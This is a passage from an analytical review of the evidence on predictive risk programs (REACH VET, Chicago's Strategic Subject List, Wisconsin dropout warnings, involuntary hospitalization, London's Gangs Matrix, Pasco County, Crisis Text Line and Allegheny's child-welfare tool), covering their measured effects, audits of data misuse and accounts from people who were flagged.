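Better screening could close only part of the racial gap in foster care. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite Michigan research that found reports about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of that difference.

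### Veterans on the REACH VET list

A before-and-after comparison would make almost any program for people in crisis look effective. Veterans tend to enter the highest risk tier just after a suicide attempt or a hospital stay, and many improve in the following months with or without intervention.

In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by running the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the program existed. They compared the 36,604 veterans who would have been on the list with 40,816 who were on it in 2017 and 2018. They also followed veterans whose risk was just too low for the list in each period, to subtract changes that affected high-risk patients generally. Most of the researchers work for the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the program.

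Listed veterans completed about 0.3 more outpatient appointments over six months than they would have otherwise. They also had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and more of those without a recent safety plan received one. The effects may be small partly because the program was still getting established. Clinicians reached only about a third of the veterans on the list in March 2017 and about 61 percent by December 2018.

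The best-known result, a "5% reduction" in recorded suicide attempts, is a reduction of 5 percentage points, and it depends heavily on how the researchers calculated it. The share of listed veterans with a recorded attempt fell by 10 points between the six months before listing and the six months after. Among the comparable veterans of 2014 and 2015, it fell by 7. After subtracting the changes among veterans just below the threshold, the program's apparent effect was 2 points. The estimate rose to 5 points only when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The 2-point estimate seems safer, because the two high-risk groups had nearly the same average age and share of men, which makes the size of that adjustment strange.

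Even that could be too high. Earlier trends in attempts were not parallel across the groups, and small differences remained after subtracting the near-threshold veterans. The measure also depends on how many attempts staff recorded before a veteran was listed. If VHA had become better at recording attempts by 2017, more veterans would have entered the list because of a recorded attempt, and the later drop would look steeper. McCarthy and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction, because clinicians in closer touch with listed veterans may learn of attempts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide part of a real reduction.

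The study detected no effect on deaths. Among listed veterans with available data, 84 of 30,288 (28 per 10,000) died by suicide within six months, compared with 92 of 36,602 (25 per 10,000) in the earlier comparison group. The adjusted estimate was 7 more suicides per 10,000 veterans, with an interval from 6 fewer to 19 more. The program could therefore have prevented close to a fifth of suicides, had no effect, or done harm. The researchers would have needed about 430,000 people to detect a 10 percent reduction, but they had cause-of-death data for about 150,000. Their results support continuing to offer appointments and safety plans, but do not establish that the monthly list saves lives.

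### People on Chicago's list

Chicago's police were unwilling to choose at random which high-scoring people went on the Strategic Subject List, so Saunders and colleagues relied on matching. This was possible because many high-scoring people were not on the list. Each district listed its own top scorers, so a score high enough for the list in a quiet district might not have been high enough in a violent one. A central unit also left some people off. The researchers took 17,754 unlisted people with an arrest link to a homicide victim and weighted them until, as a group, they resembled the 426 listed people in age, race, arrests and past police contact. The weights were so uneven that the comparison group's effective sample size was only 273. Its average risk score was still lower than the listed group's, 209 against 269, and the researchers adjusted for that separately.

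Over the following year, listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar unlisted people. They did have more contact with the police. They were about 50 percent more likely to have at least one contact card, which officers fill in to record an encounter, though officers may also have filled in more cards for people on the list. They were not significantly more likely to be arrested overall.

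The city's homicides fell by about four a month when the list came out. But Saunders and colleagues found drops at least as large when they pretended the program had begun in any of the previous six months. Homicides had already been falling, and the list made no visible difference.

Listed people were 2.88 times as likely as the matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate rests on only nine such arrests among listed people and five in the comparison group, and the uncertainty ranges from about 1.2 to nearly 7 times. The researchers also tested five outcomes related to violence, which increases the chance that one of them would look significant by luck.

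If the list did raise the number of arrests, it may have led people to shoot others, perhaps because police attention provoked them or marked them out in their neighborhoods, or detectives may have used it to find suspects. Saunders and colleagues find the use by detectives more plausible. Chicago police told the researchers that they looked at people on the list when a shooting occurred. Shooters and victims are often the same people, so if listed people had become more violent, they would probably have been shot more often too, but their risk of being shot was, if anything, slightly lower. The extra police contact also did not account for the extra arrests, and district commanders, who spoke freely about the program's problems, never mentioned a surge in shootings.

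The dates of the shootings could have helped show whether the list backfired, since it could not have caused a shooting that happened before it existed. But the police had a date for only five of the nine. Four of those five shootings took place after the list came out, about the same proportion as among unlisted people. Saunders and colleagues conclude that they have no convincing evidence that the list backfired but cannot rule it out.

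Their matching has another weakness that could account for the arrests without either explanation. The central unit chose people for the list partly on police intelligence, which the researchers did not have in their data. If the unit favored people whom officers already suspected of violence, those people would probably have had more arrests for shootings even without a list. The same bias could hide a benefit, since if the program protected people in unusual danger, their outcomes might look only average. The firmest conclusion is that the pilot brought more police contact to people who already had a lot of it, with no sign that it made them safer.

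### Students with a dropout warning

Wisconsin's dropout warnings had a clear cutoff that researchers could use to compare students. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department gave schools a yearly score estimating each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, and a label of low, moderate or high risk. Counselors used the labels mainly to sort students entering ninth grade. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first but did not require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department did not systematically collect data on what schools did with the scores.

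In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts of on-time graduation for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The scores ranked students well. Nearly 97 percent of those labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those at moderate risk and just under 70 percent of those at high risk. But the scores underestimated individual students' chances of graduating on time.

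The model underestimated white students' chances of graduating by more than it did non-white students'. White students who in fact had an 80 percent chance of graduating received scores of around 0.35, while non-white students with the same chance received about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the white students first, so non-white students could be placed later on the list even though the model was more accurate about them.

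To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students on either side of each cutoff. Students who narrowly received a high-risk label graduated on time 4.8 percentage points more often than students who narrowly avoided one, with an interval from −2 to 11.6 points. At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the students labeled moderate-risk graduated on time 2.2 points more often, and that interval also included zero. The analysis covered only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year, so schools that ignored it altogether do not explain the weak result.

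The estimates are too imprecise to prove that the warnings failed, though they are sometimes taken as proof. A 5-point improvement would be as large as the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Only about 1,900 students were close enough to the high-risk cutoff to be included in the comparison. The design also measures the label's effect on students near the cutoff, not on students at much greater risk or on a school's general approach. A randomized trial of similar systems in 73 Midwestern schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

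Perdomo and colleagues' stronger objection to the system is that the state may not have needed to score individual children at all. Adding a student's own test scores, absences and disciplinary record improved the forecasts only slightly over those based on the characteristics of the student's school and district. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues calculate that giving extra help to students in schools like these would raise graduation rates about as much as choosing students by their individual scores, if the help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate.

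That condition will not always hold. A student with a serious problem at home in a well-funded school would get nothing from a program aimed at poor districts. Perdomo and colleagues also caution against applying the result to places such as New York City, whose social and geographic makeup may be very different from Wisconsin's. Still, a school-wide program labels nobody and needs far less personal data, which is a reason to prefer it when the two approaches work about equally well.

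### Involuntary hospitalization in judgment-call cases

American hospitals carry out about 1.2 million involuntary psychiatric hospitalizations a year. Before each one, a doctor makes a protective prediction without an algorithm, judging whether a person's mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied what happened to people in Allegheny County after that judgment.

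Involuntary commitment often starts when a relative calls a county hotline. If an official decides the account is serious enough, police take the person to an emergency department, where a doctor has to examine them within two hours. The doctor can have the patient held for up to five days, and a court can extend the stay. Patients see whichever doctor is free next, so their assignment among the doctors on a shift is close to random. Hospitals sometimes steer returning patients and older people to particular doctors, so Emanuel and colleagues studied only adults under 65 who were being examined for the first time.

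Emanuel and colleagues' sample covers 16,630 examinations by 424 doctors between 2014 and 2023. Doctors ordered hospitalization in 78 percent of the examinations, but one doctor admitted only 11 percent of patients, while 46 admitted every patient they saw. The researchers estimate that 43 percent of patients were judgment calls, meaning that some doctors would admit them and others would release them.

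| Within three months of the examination | If released | Added by hospitalization |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 1.0 point |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 2.6 points |

For judgment-call patients, hospitalization nearly doubled the harms it was meant to prevent, with about one extra death for every 100 patients admitted and one extra person charged with violence for every 38. But a plain comparison of admitted and released patients showed no significant difference in either outcome.

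The comparison depends on the doctors having similar patients. The personal characteristics that predicted hospitalization, such as age and education, did not predict which doctor a patient would see, which supports this assumption. The results were similar when the researchers allowed for the possibility that a doctor might be cautious about suicide but relaxed about violence.

Other assumptions are harder to check. A ward team takes over once a patient is admitted, so the emergency doctor's other habits should then have little influence. But the emergency doctor usually makes the outpatient referral for patients who go home. If doctors who admit few patients discharge the rest more carefully, part of the apparent harm of hospitalization would be the benefit of a careful discharge. Emanuel and colleagues also left out people who entered hospital voluntarily, some of them after a doctor had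 declined to force them. If those patients were unusually ill, leaving them out would make release look safer than it was. Neither problem seems likely to turn a large benefit into a large harm, but either could exaggerate the estimated harm.

The researchers looked for reasons a hospital stay might be dangerous. Someone whom police take away without warning may be unable to call their employer. Patients who were working had earned about $6,100 on average in the quarter before the examination, and hospitalization reduced earnings in the next quarter by about $1,100. Among people who had not stayed in a homeless shelter during the previous year, it also raised shelter use in the following month by 1.5 percentage points. Losing a job or a home could plausibly drive a person in crisis toward suicide, drugs or violence.

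Lost earnings cannot fully explain the rise in deaths, because deaths also rose among people whom hospitals held for five days or less, and the researchers found no significant fall in earnings in that group. They found little support for a loss of drug tolerance in hospital as the cause. Deaths rose over several months instead of clustering just after release, and the increase was clear among patients with no diagnosed addiction. Hospitalized patients also did not use less outpatient care afterwards. Some may have lost trust in relatives or doctors, but the study could not measure that well. When the researchers compared people whom lenient and strict hotline officials had sent for examination, they found no significant effect of the examination itself, though the estimates were very imprecise.

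Emanuel and colleagues stress, in the paper and in *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization*, that the findings concern only patients on whom doctors might disagree, and so don't imply that a hospital should release someone whom every doctor would admit. The findings also may not apply in places that hospitalize fewer people. Allegheny's doctors admit an unusually large share, possibly because a mentally ill man shot several people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. Where doctors admit only the most severely ill, the patients on whom they disagree will be sicker and may have more to gain from hospitalization.

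Within those limits, this is the best evidence in the section that a coercive intervention can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. An agency that lowers its threshold for intervening adds people whose risk is less clear, and these are the patients whom hospitalization seems to have harmed in Allegheny. Admitting every doubtful case as a precaution therefore probably does not make those patients safer.

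### Child removal

Doyle (2007) and Gross and Baron (2022) both studied foster care by comparing similar children whose cases went to officials more or less inclined to remove them from their homes. Such studies can reach opposite conclusions and both be right, because the children whose removal depends on which official handles the case differ from place to place.

Suppose removal helps children whose risk of serious harm at home is above 20 percent and hurts children whose risk is lower. If a county removes every child above about 10 percent, its officials will disagree mostly about children near that level, and a study of those disputed cases will find that removal does harm. If a county removes only children above about 30 percent, the children in disputed cases will be in far more danger, and the same kind of study will find that removal helps. Neither study would measure the effect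 of removal on the average child in that county's care.

What removal and staying at home involve also varies. Removal can mean three months with a grandmother while a parent gets treatment, or years in a series of strangers' homes, and a child who stays at home may have a family that gets regular visits and practical help, or no support. Researchers also measure different outcomes. A child may be safer from injury in the year after removal but do worse at school or as an adult, so a study of injuries alone could favor removal while a study of adult earnings counts against it. To apply any of these results, an agency would need to know how severe its disputed cases are and what it can offer the families it leaves together.

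This uncertainty also applies to the Allegheny screening tool. If removal there harms children in marginal cases, a tool that finds more such children could be accurate by the county's measure and still leave them worse off. Rittenhouse and other researchers are now studying children on either side of the score that triggers a default investigation, which should show more directly whether being investigated helps a child.

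## Audits and official inquiries into how protective data were used

Evaluations of protective programs mostly examine what happened when an agency acted on a forecast roughly as planned. Auditors, regulators and courts have instead examined who else obtained the data and what they did with it. Their findings are the main evidence on mission creep. These inquiries explain well how it happens but cannot show how common it is, because investigators usually respond to complaints and an agency that guarded its data carefully would rarely attract an inquiry.

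### Chicago's scores in arrest reports and prosecutions

Chicago's Strategic Subject List began as a pilot with 426 names. By July 2018 the police had scored 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Later versions of the model scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, whatever the offense. The program was supposed to find likely victims as well as likely shooters, but these versions left out gunshot victims who had never been arrested, because the department assigned identification numbers only to people it had arrested and fingerprinted.

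Police officials did not agree on what the scores were for. Several, including a bureau chief, told the inspectors that the models existed only to guide "custom notifications", visits meant to connect people at risk with social services. But the department's written orders also allowed district commanders to use a score as one of ten criteria for choosing people for a joint program with county prosecutors to convict and imprison repeat offenders. The scores were also part of the department's strategy against gangs.

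Even the visits could hurt the people who received them, because under the department's order, someone who had received a notification could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The score behind the visit counted arrests whether or not they led to a conviction, so a person might face heavier charges partly because of an accusation that a court had rejected. Both the visits and the rule on charges continued after the department retired the models.

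In *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, Posadas (2017) analyzed data that the Chicago Sun-Times had obtained after a legal battle. Police had said that only people with scores of 250 and above came to their attention, but 287,404 people, or 72 percent of those in the data, scored over 250, so the threshold did little to narrow the search. Age alone accounted for about 89 percent of the variation in scores. Posadas also counted 133,474 people with no arrests, which conflicts with the Inspector General's account that everyone with a score had been arrested at some point. The Inspector General is probably right, since the inspectors could use the department's internal dashboards and the city described the released file as arrest data.

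Every sworn officer could look up the scores, whatever their duties. Posadas notes that the department had directed officers to leave them out of police reports. In March 2015, however, the department began mentioning them in arrest reports, which made them available to any outside agency that received those reports. The county sheriff signed a data-sharing agreement in July 2015, and prosecutors sometimes received records that included defendants' scores, although senior technical staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access. The mayor's office received emails about the previous day's shootings that sometimes mentioned whether the victim or offender had a score. The sheriff's uses of the scores included a protective one, a voluntary program that taught conflict resolution and anger management to people in custody. But staff at the outside agencies said they had received no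 guidelines on how to use the scores.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's advisory documents the possible uses of the scores much better than their actual use. It does not count the people whom prosecutors pursued because of a score, and a reliable count may be impossible because the department did not monitor how anyone used the scores.

The department ended the program on November 1, 2019, before the advisory came out. A police spokesman told the Associated Press (*Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*) that the decision followed a review by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND had concluded that the model might be able to identify people at higher risk of being shot, but that its scores went out of date too quickly to help police much. The federal grants, totaling $3.8 million, had just run out, which was probably also a factor. The Inspector General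 asked the department to delete the scores from its databases and stop outside agencies from seeing them, which is difficult when those agencies already hold arrest reports that contain the scores.

### Victims and suspects on London's Gangs Violence Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police started its Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012 to reduce gang violence and to protect young people whom gangs exploited or threatened. Officers scored each person on evidence of violence and weapons offenses, and on intelligence that the person had access to weapons, was involved in gang violence or was at risk from it. They then graded each person red, amber or green. The color could stand for the harm a person might do or the danger that person was in.

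Amnesty International's *Gangs Matrix* reports that 3,806 people were on the Metropolitan Police Service (Met)'s gang database in October 2017, 78 percent of them Black. Amnesty's concerns led the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, to investigate. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s investigation into the Metropolitan Police Service’s Gangs Matrix* (2018) accepts that the database had a valid purpose but describes serious breaches of the law in how the Met ran it.

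One of the breaches concerned victims. SCL's *Met Police’s use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018) quotes the regulator's enforcement notice, which found that at least some officers presumed that anyone who had been the victim of more than one gang-related crime had gang associations. The Met's guidance also told officers to count violence against a person as part of that person's crime history when calculating the score. The regulator acknowledged that the officers' assumption was sometimes correct. But the entry did not record that someone was listed mainly as a victim, so a housing officer or teacher who received it could not have known.

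The Met shared the full, unredacted list with a range of public and private bodies, often without encryption. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Met did not distinguish between people rated high-risk and low-risk when sharing the list, and had no agreements about what recipients could do with the data. According to the regulator, people could be denied services merely for being on the list.

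The Met had a reason to share names, because councils can move threatened teenagers to another area and charities can provide mentors only if they know who needs help. But the same name can also reach a landlord who is considering an eviction. Liberty's *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022) lists immigration, benefits and driver licensing authorities among the possible recipients, along with schools and housing providers. Liberty, a human rights organization that sued the Met, argues that people on the list risked school exclusion, eviction, deportation and the loss of their children to care. These risks are plausible, but neither Liberty nor the regulator counts how many people suffered these harms.

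The best-documented leak came from the London borough of Newham. In January 2017 a council employee emailed 44 people redacted and unredacted versions of the list, with the addresses, birth dates and alleged gangs of 203 people. Between May and September, rival gang members obtained photographs of the unredacted version through Snapchat. Newham had several serious incidents of gang violence that year, and some of the victims were on the leaked list. The ICO fined the council £145,000 but said it could not establish whether the leak had caused any particular attack. The council had not reported the breach and did not begin its own investigation until December.

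After the 2018 findings, the Met stopped sharing data with outside bodies that had not signed an agreement, and the mayor's office reviewed the list. By February 2021, the review had led the Met to remove more than 1,000 young Black Londoners from the list because there was little or no evidence linking them to gangs, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor steps up overhaul of Met's Gang Violence Matrix* (2021). The Met settled Liberty's case in November 2022, days before the hearing. By Liberty's account, the Met admitted operating the list unlawfully and breaching the right to private and family life, and agreed to remove more than a thousand further names. In its press release, *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022), the Met still called such tools "essential in protecting the public".

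The Met's evidence that the list saves lives is an analysis of 7,000 people who had been on it. Their convictions, cautions and warnings rose before police added them, fell sharply while they were on the list and kept falling after they came off it. The number of times they were victims of crime followed a similar pattern. But police add people when their offending is near its peak. Some then go to prison and the rest get older, so their offending would probably have fallen anyway. The musician Awate Suleiman, one of the claimants, said the mayor's researchers claimed to have allowed for ageing but could not explain why being on the list would improve anyone's life.

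The Met stopped using the list on February 13, 2024, and planned to destroy the data a year later. According to Ffrench and Whitfield, its replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, scores people on various offenses, limits how long they stay on it and is not shared with partner agencies. Those changes address much of what the regulator criticized. But 67 percent of the people on the new list are Black, and Ffrench, whose organization was the other claimant, objects that the Met has not been able to explain why.

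### Pasco County's "at-risk" students

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, began a program of "intelligence-led policing" in 2011. It kept a list of "prolific offenders", many of them under 18, whom it expected to commit more crimes. It also used school and child welfare records to identify students as likely future offenders. Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program* reports that deputies graded students in a spreadsheet on what they had done and what had happened to them. Police could therefore treat a child as a suspect partly because the child had been a victim.

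The office rejected that description. It said in a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2021) that both programs were "focused on serving our community" and that neither tried to predict crimes. According to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024), a spokeswoman said in 2022 that the program tried to connect past offenders with resources and had reduced crime.

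Internal documents suggest a different aim. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) is an account from the Institute for Justice, the law firm that sued the sheriff on behalf of four residents. Deputies repeatedly visited the homes of listed people and looked for reasons to cite them or their families, such as long grass, missing house numbers or unvaccinated pets. In one email, a deputy described the aim as getting listed people "to move away or go to prison". A second deputy's annual review named helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses as his most significant accomplishment, and his supervisor praised him for it. The plaintiffs' lawyers naturally chose the worst documents, but these are employees' own words to colleagues, so they are better evidence of the office's aim than its statements to the press.

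In FOX 13 News' *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, plaintiff Robert Jones said that deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year, arresting his teenage son 16 times and Jones himself six times.

The court dismissed the residents' claim of unequal treatment in March 2022 because people on the list did not belong to a group with special legal protection and the law did not recognize a fundamental right to be free from arrest, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. But the sheriff settled on the eve of trial in December 2024. He admitted that deputies had exceeded what the Fourth Amendment allows when they approach someone's home, and that the visits had interfered with family relationships and the plaintiffs' liberty. He also promised never to revive the program, and the court kept the power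 to enforce that promise. The plaintiffs received $105,000 from a fund that insures Florida sheriffs, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

Those admissions all concern what deputies did at people's homes and do not settle whether a sheriff may use a child's school or welfare records to forecast crime. The US Justice Department separately reached a settlement with the school district over discrimination against students with disabilities, including in threat assessments and referrals to police. A coalition of local groups points out in SPLC's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement* that the settlement does not directly address the sheriff's program.

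### Crisis Text Line and its commercial affiliate

Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit launched in 2013, gives free counseling by text message. Unlike the police forces, it had a board that debated each new use of its data. One of its founding directors, the technology researcher danah boyd (2022), describes in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* how those uses multiplied. The helpline had to store messages so that one counselor could take over from another and people could resume a conversation days later. It then began to use old conversations to train counselors. When too many people texted at once, it used the data to predict which were in the most physical danger, so that counselors could answer them first. Later it gave outside researchers limited access to messages from which it had removed identifying details.

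Each of these uses was plausibly connected to helping people in crisis. The board then let the helpline's founder start a company, Loris.ai, to teach crisis communication skills to businesses. The board refused to give the company full access to the helpline's systems but agreed to share scrubbed data, much as it did with researchers. In return, the helpline got a significant stake in the company. Some directors hoped the income would make the helpline less dependent on donors. Boyd hoped that if more people learned these skills, fewer would need a crisis line.

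The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that the company Loris used the helpline's data to develop software that helps customer service agents judge a customer's mood and write replies. Loris advertised that its system drew on nearly 200 million messages from the helpline.

Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement within days of Politico's report on it in January 2022. Loris had not accessed any data since early 2020. The helpline's leadership changed that year after staff raised serious concerns about the organization, and the board froze the agreement but put off deciding its future. Boyd, who chaired the board for part of that time, writes that she chose to prioritize other problems. She now thinks she was wrong to vote for the arrangement.

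In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, chief executive Trujillo (2025) writes that the helpline has never made money from personally identifiable information, gained nothing financially from Loris, and required Loris to return or delete any data it had accessed. Trujillo discloses having worked for Omidyar Network, an investor in Loris. Trujillo answers the accusation of profiteering better than the one about consent. Everyone who texted the helpline received a link to terms that allowed data sharing, but boyd acknowledges that nobody in crisis reads such terms. EPIC (2022), a privacy organization that had supported the use of scrubbed data for academic research, objected that commercial use was unethical however carefully the helpline had processed the messages.

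None of these accounts identifies a texter whom the data sharing exposed or harmed. The more likely harm is that people who no longer trust the helpline will not text it, and no record would show how many stayed away.

### Records of past help in the Allegheny tool

Allegheny County calculates its predictive child protection score from existing records, many of which agencies created when they treated someone's mental illness or enrolled a family in public benefits. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, examined how the tool used such records. The county supplied the model's weights, data on reports from 2010 to 2014, and three months of scores from early 2021.

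The auditors argue that developers make policy through decisions they think are technical. In an early report, the tool's developers described their threshold for selecting variables as "rather arbitrary". That threshold could have determined whether a parent's psychiatric diagnosis affected the chance of an investigation.

In the 2021 version, the score could depend on whether the alleged perpetrator had ever used the county's behavioral health services. The auditors found people in the data who were identical on every other variable in the model, and those with such a record scored up to three points higher on the 20-point scale. The county has these records only for people who use public services, so a parent who gets public treatment for depression can look more dangerous than one who pays a private therapist, or one who is just as ill and gets no treatment. If parents learned this, some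 might avoid treatment, which could put their children at greater risk.

How the tool combines the scores of children in a household may matter more than any one variable. In the auditors' hypothetical example, a report concerns a five-year-old who scores 5 and has siblings who score 10 and 18. The screener sees a "high-risk" notice because of the oldest child's score, although the report is about the youngest. When the auditors looked at children individually, Black and non-Black children received most scores at similar rates. When scores were combined by household, the tool classified 33 percent of Black households as high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Differences in household size did not explain this gap.

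The household rule is defensible, since county staff have to assess every child on a report anyway, but elected officials would normally debate this kind of decision. The developers also mostly reported the tool's accuracy for individual children, although screeners see the scores by household. When measured by household, the tool sometimes looked less accurate and its racial disparities looked larger.

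The audit calculates only what the tool would recommend, not what screeners decide, so it does not contradict Rittenhouse and colleagues' finding that the racial gap in investigations narrowed after screeners began using the tool.

The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received no reply by publication. The county had earlier defended the tool as "more accurate" and "inherently more transparent" than its existing way of making decisions. That defense does not address the household rule or the use of treatment records.

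### Why the data spread

Putting likely victims and likely offenders on one list makes some statistical sense, because in gun violence they are often the same people. But the two risks call for different responses. A likely victim may need a safe place to live, while police may want to watch a likely offender. If the score does not distinguish the two, whoever reads it decides how to respond, and police officers are trained and equipped mainly for enforcement. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended that any future program specify whether a score means a person is likely to be a victim, an offender or both.

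Agencies also kept data long after it stopped being informative. Chicago did not update its scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so people who stayed out of trouble kept their old scores, and people first arrested after August 2016 had none. Even a careful outside analyst, Posadas, did not know this, and wrote in June 2017 that police recalculated the scores every day, when they were ten months old. In London, the Met set no limit on how long it could keep a person's data. When officers in some boroughs removed people from the Matrix, they kept the names on informal lists of "gang associates" on their own drives and continued to monitor them.

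Allegheny's model was designed to count some records permanently. It had variables for whether anyone in the household had *ever* been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits, and a parent could do nothing to change them. At least one of the benefits variables applied to 97 percent of Black households in the reports and 80 percent of other households. When the ACLU auditors refitted the model without these variables, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. The county could apparently have let old records lapse with almost no loss of accuracy, though the AUC can stay nearly the same even when predictions change for the highest-scoring families, who matter most here. In reports that listed five or more people, the racial gap in recommended investigations would also have shrunk only modestly, from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

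Wide access does more damage when readers misunderstand the data. One Chicago commander estimated that 95 percent of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were gang members. In fact, 16 percent were confirmed members. The only training material for commanders described an older version of the model, and two commanders knew of no formal training. A log of who looked up the scores and why might have exposed such mistakes, but the department did not check how officers used the scores.

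Cutting off access entirely keeps London's new list from leaking through a council's email, but it also keeps youth workers from using the list to learn which teenagers are in danger. Controls on access would not have prevented what happened at Crisis Text Line, because the board itself approved the new use. It had contracts, privacy procedures and a director who specialized in technology ethics. But it had no fixed limit on the purposes the data could serve, so it judged each proposal against the last one it had accepted.

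Outsiders exposed most of these problems. Journalists revealed the practices in Pasco and at Crisis Text Line, and a human rights organization prompted the London inquiry. People can't easily complain about a secret list if they don't know they are on it. Suleiman spent more than 30 months trying to find out whether he was on the Matrix, and learned only after suing that he was not. The agencies were not reliable sources either. Chicago's technical staff were wrong about who had access. According to Southern Legal Counsel, which brought the case, a Florida appeals court found that Pasco's sheriff had unlawfully withheld records about his program. Programs that attract an inquiry are probably worse than average, but the absence of a scandal elsewhere is weak evidence that an agency has used its data only for their original purpose.

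## Case reports, interviews and surveys of people who were flagged

A flag can hurt people even when the agency never forces anything on them. Others may treat them as dangerous, and they may come to feel that they are expected to fail or do harm. People who fear being flagged may avoid the doctors, teachers and counselors who could help them. The large statistical studies count arrests, removals and deaths, so they mostly miss these harms. Evidence of them comes mainly from people who told their stories to reporters, lawyers or campaigners.

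Accounts from people who were flagged can show that a harm is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. Reporters look for people whom a system has wronged, and lawyers need clients with a grievance. A student whom a counselor helped after an alert has little reason to call a newspaper. Agencies often decline to discuss individual cases, so the public record tends to contain only the flagged person's side.

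### Robert McDaniel and Chicago's list

The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) reports that in mid-2013, two uniformed police officers and two civilians came to the home of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old in Chicago's Austin neighborhood. They told him that an algorithm had placed him among the people in the city most likely to be involved in a shooting, though they did not know whether he would fire the gun or be shot. They offered him help finding a job or getting mental health care. The police also warned him that they would be watching him.

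McDaniel had been arrested for marijuana offenses and street gambling, but never for violence. His best friend had been killed, according to Knight Science Journalism's summary of the Chicago Tribune's original report on the visit. The first version of the Strategic Subject List scored people based on arrests with others who later became homicide victims. If police had ever arrested the two friends together, the friend's death would have raised McDaniel's score.

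When McDaniel's neighbors saw the police arrive and then leave without him, some wondered whether he had made a deal. They suspected him of being an informer, and friends stopped talking to him. The police treated him as a likely criminal. McDaniel says officers began hanging around the shop where he worked and questioning his managers. On one visit they had the owner open a safe, found a little marijuana and charged McDaniel with possession.

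McDaniel gave interviews to clear his name, including one for a German documentary released in 2017, but the film crew made his neighbors more suspicious. Later, a group of men asked him whether he was an informer. A day or two after that, someone in a passing car shot him in the knee. McDaniel says a person connected to the shooter then told him that a lot of people did not believe his story. In August 2020, two gunmen ambushed him in an alley near his home and shot him again. He believes he was shot both times because people thought he was working with the police.

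Parts of this account are hard to check. The Verge found no police record of the first shooting, but Chicago police release such records only to people who can give the date and place, and McDaniel does not remember the date. The police declined to comment on his case. A surveillance video shows the second attack. McDaniel is the only source for the attackers' motives.

The shootings also match the model's forecast. Austin covers about 3 percent of Chicago's area but had nearly 10 percent of its homicides in 2020, and McDaniel might have been shot there even without the police visit. His account of what he heard after the first shooting is the best reason to think the forecast helped cause the shootings. Even so, publicity about the list may have endangered him as much as the visit did, and a man on the list who had not been filmed might have been safer.

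Saunders and colleagues found that people on the list were no more likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it. That suggests McDaniel's experience was unusual, but a study of 426 listed people could easily miss a few cases like his. The study also followed people for only one year, and McDaniel was probably first shot after that year.

The visit itself was among the milder responses in the Chicago pilot because it came with an offer of help, but neighbors could see only the police on the porch. An agency that wants to offer someone a job or counseling can avoid this particular danger by making the offer without uniformed officers present.

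### The Hackneys and disability in Allegheny County

Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who live near Pittsburgh and have intellectual disabilities, lost custody of their baby daughter in November 2021. She had begun refusing her bottle at seven months, during a national shortage of formula. Her pediatrician sent the family to a hospital, where staff treated her for dehydration and malnutrition. On November 10 the county received a report through the state's child abuse hotline that the parents did not seem to understand she needed to be fed more often, and it took custody of her eight days later.

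The parents say a misunderstanding contributed. Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* reports that a caseworker asked Andrew how often he fed the baby, and he took the question literally and said twice a day. His wife, mother and sister took turns with the other feeds. Ward (2024), in *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby*, reports the family's claim that the baby was eating six to nine times a day while the caseworker's notes recorded two or three. In early 2023 doctors diagnosed the girl with a disorder that can disrupt her sense of taste, and the family's lawyer said she had continued to struggle with eating in foster care.

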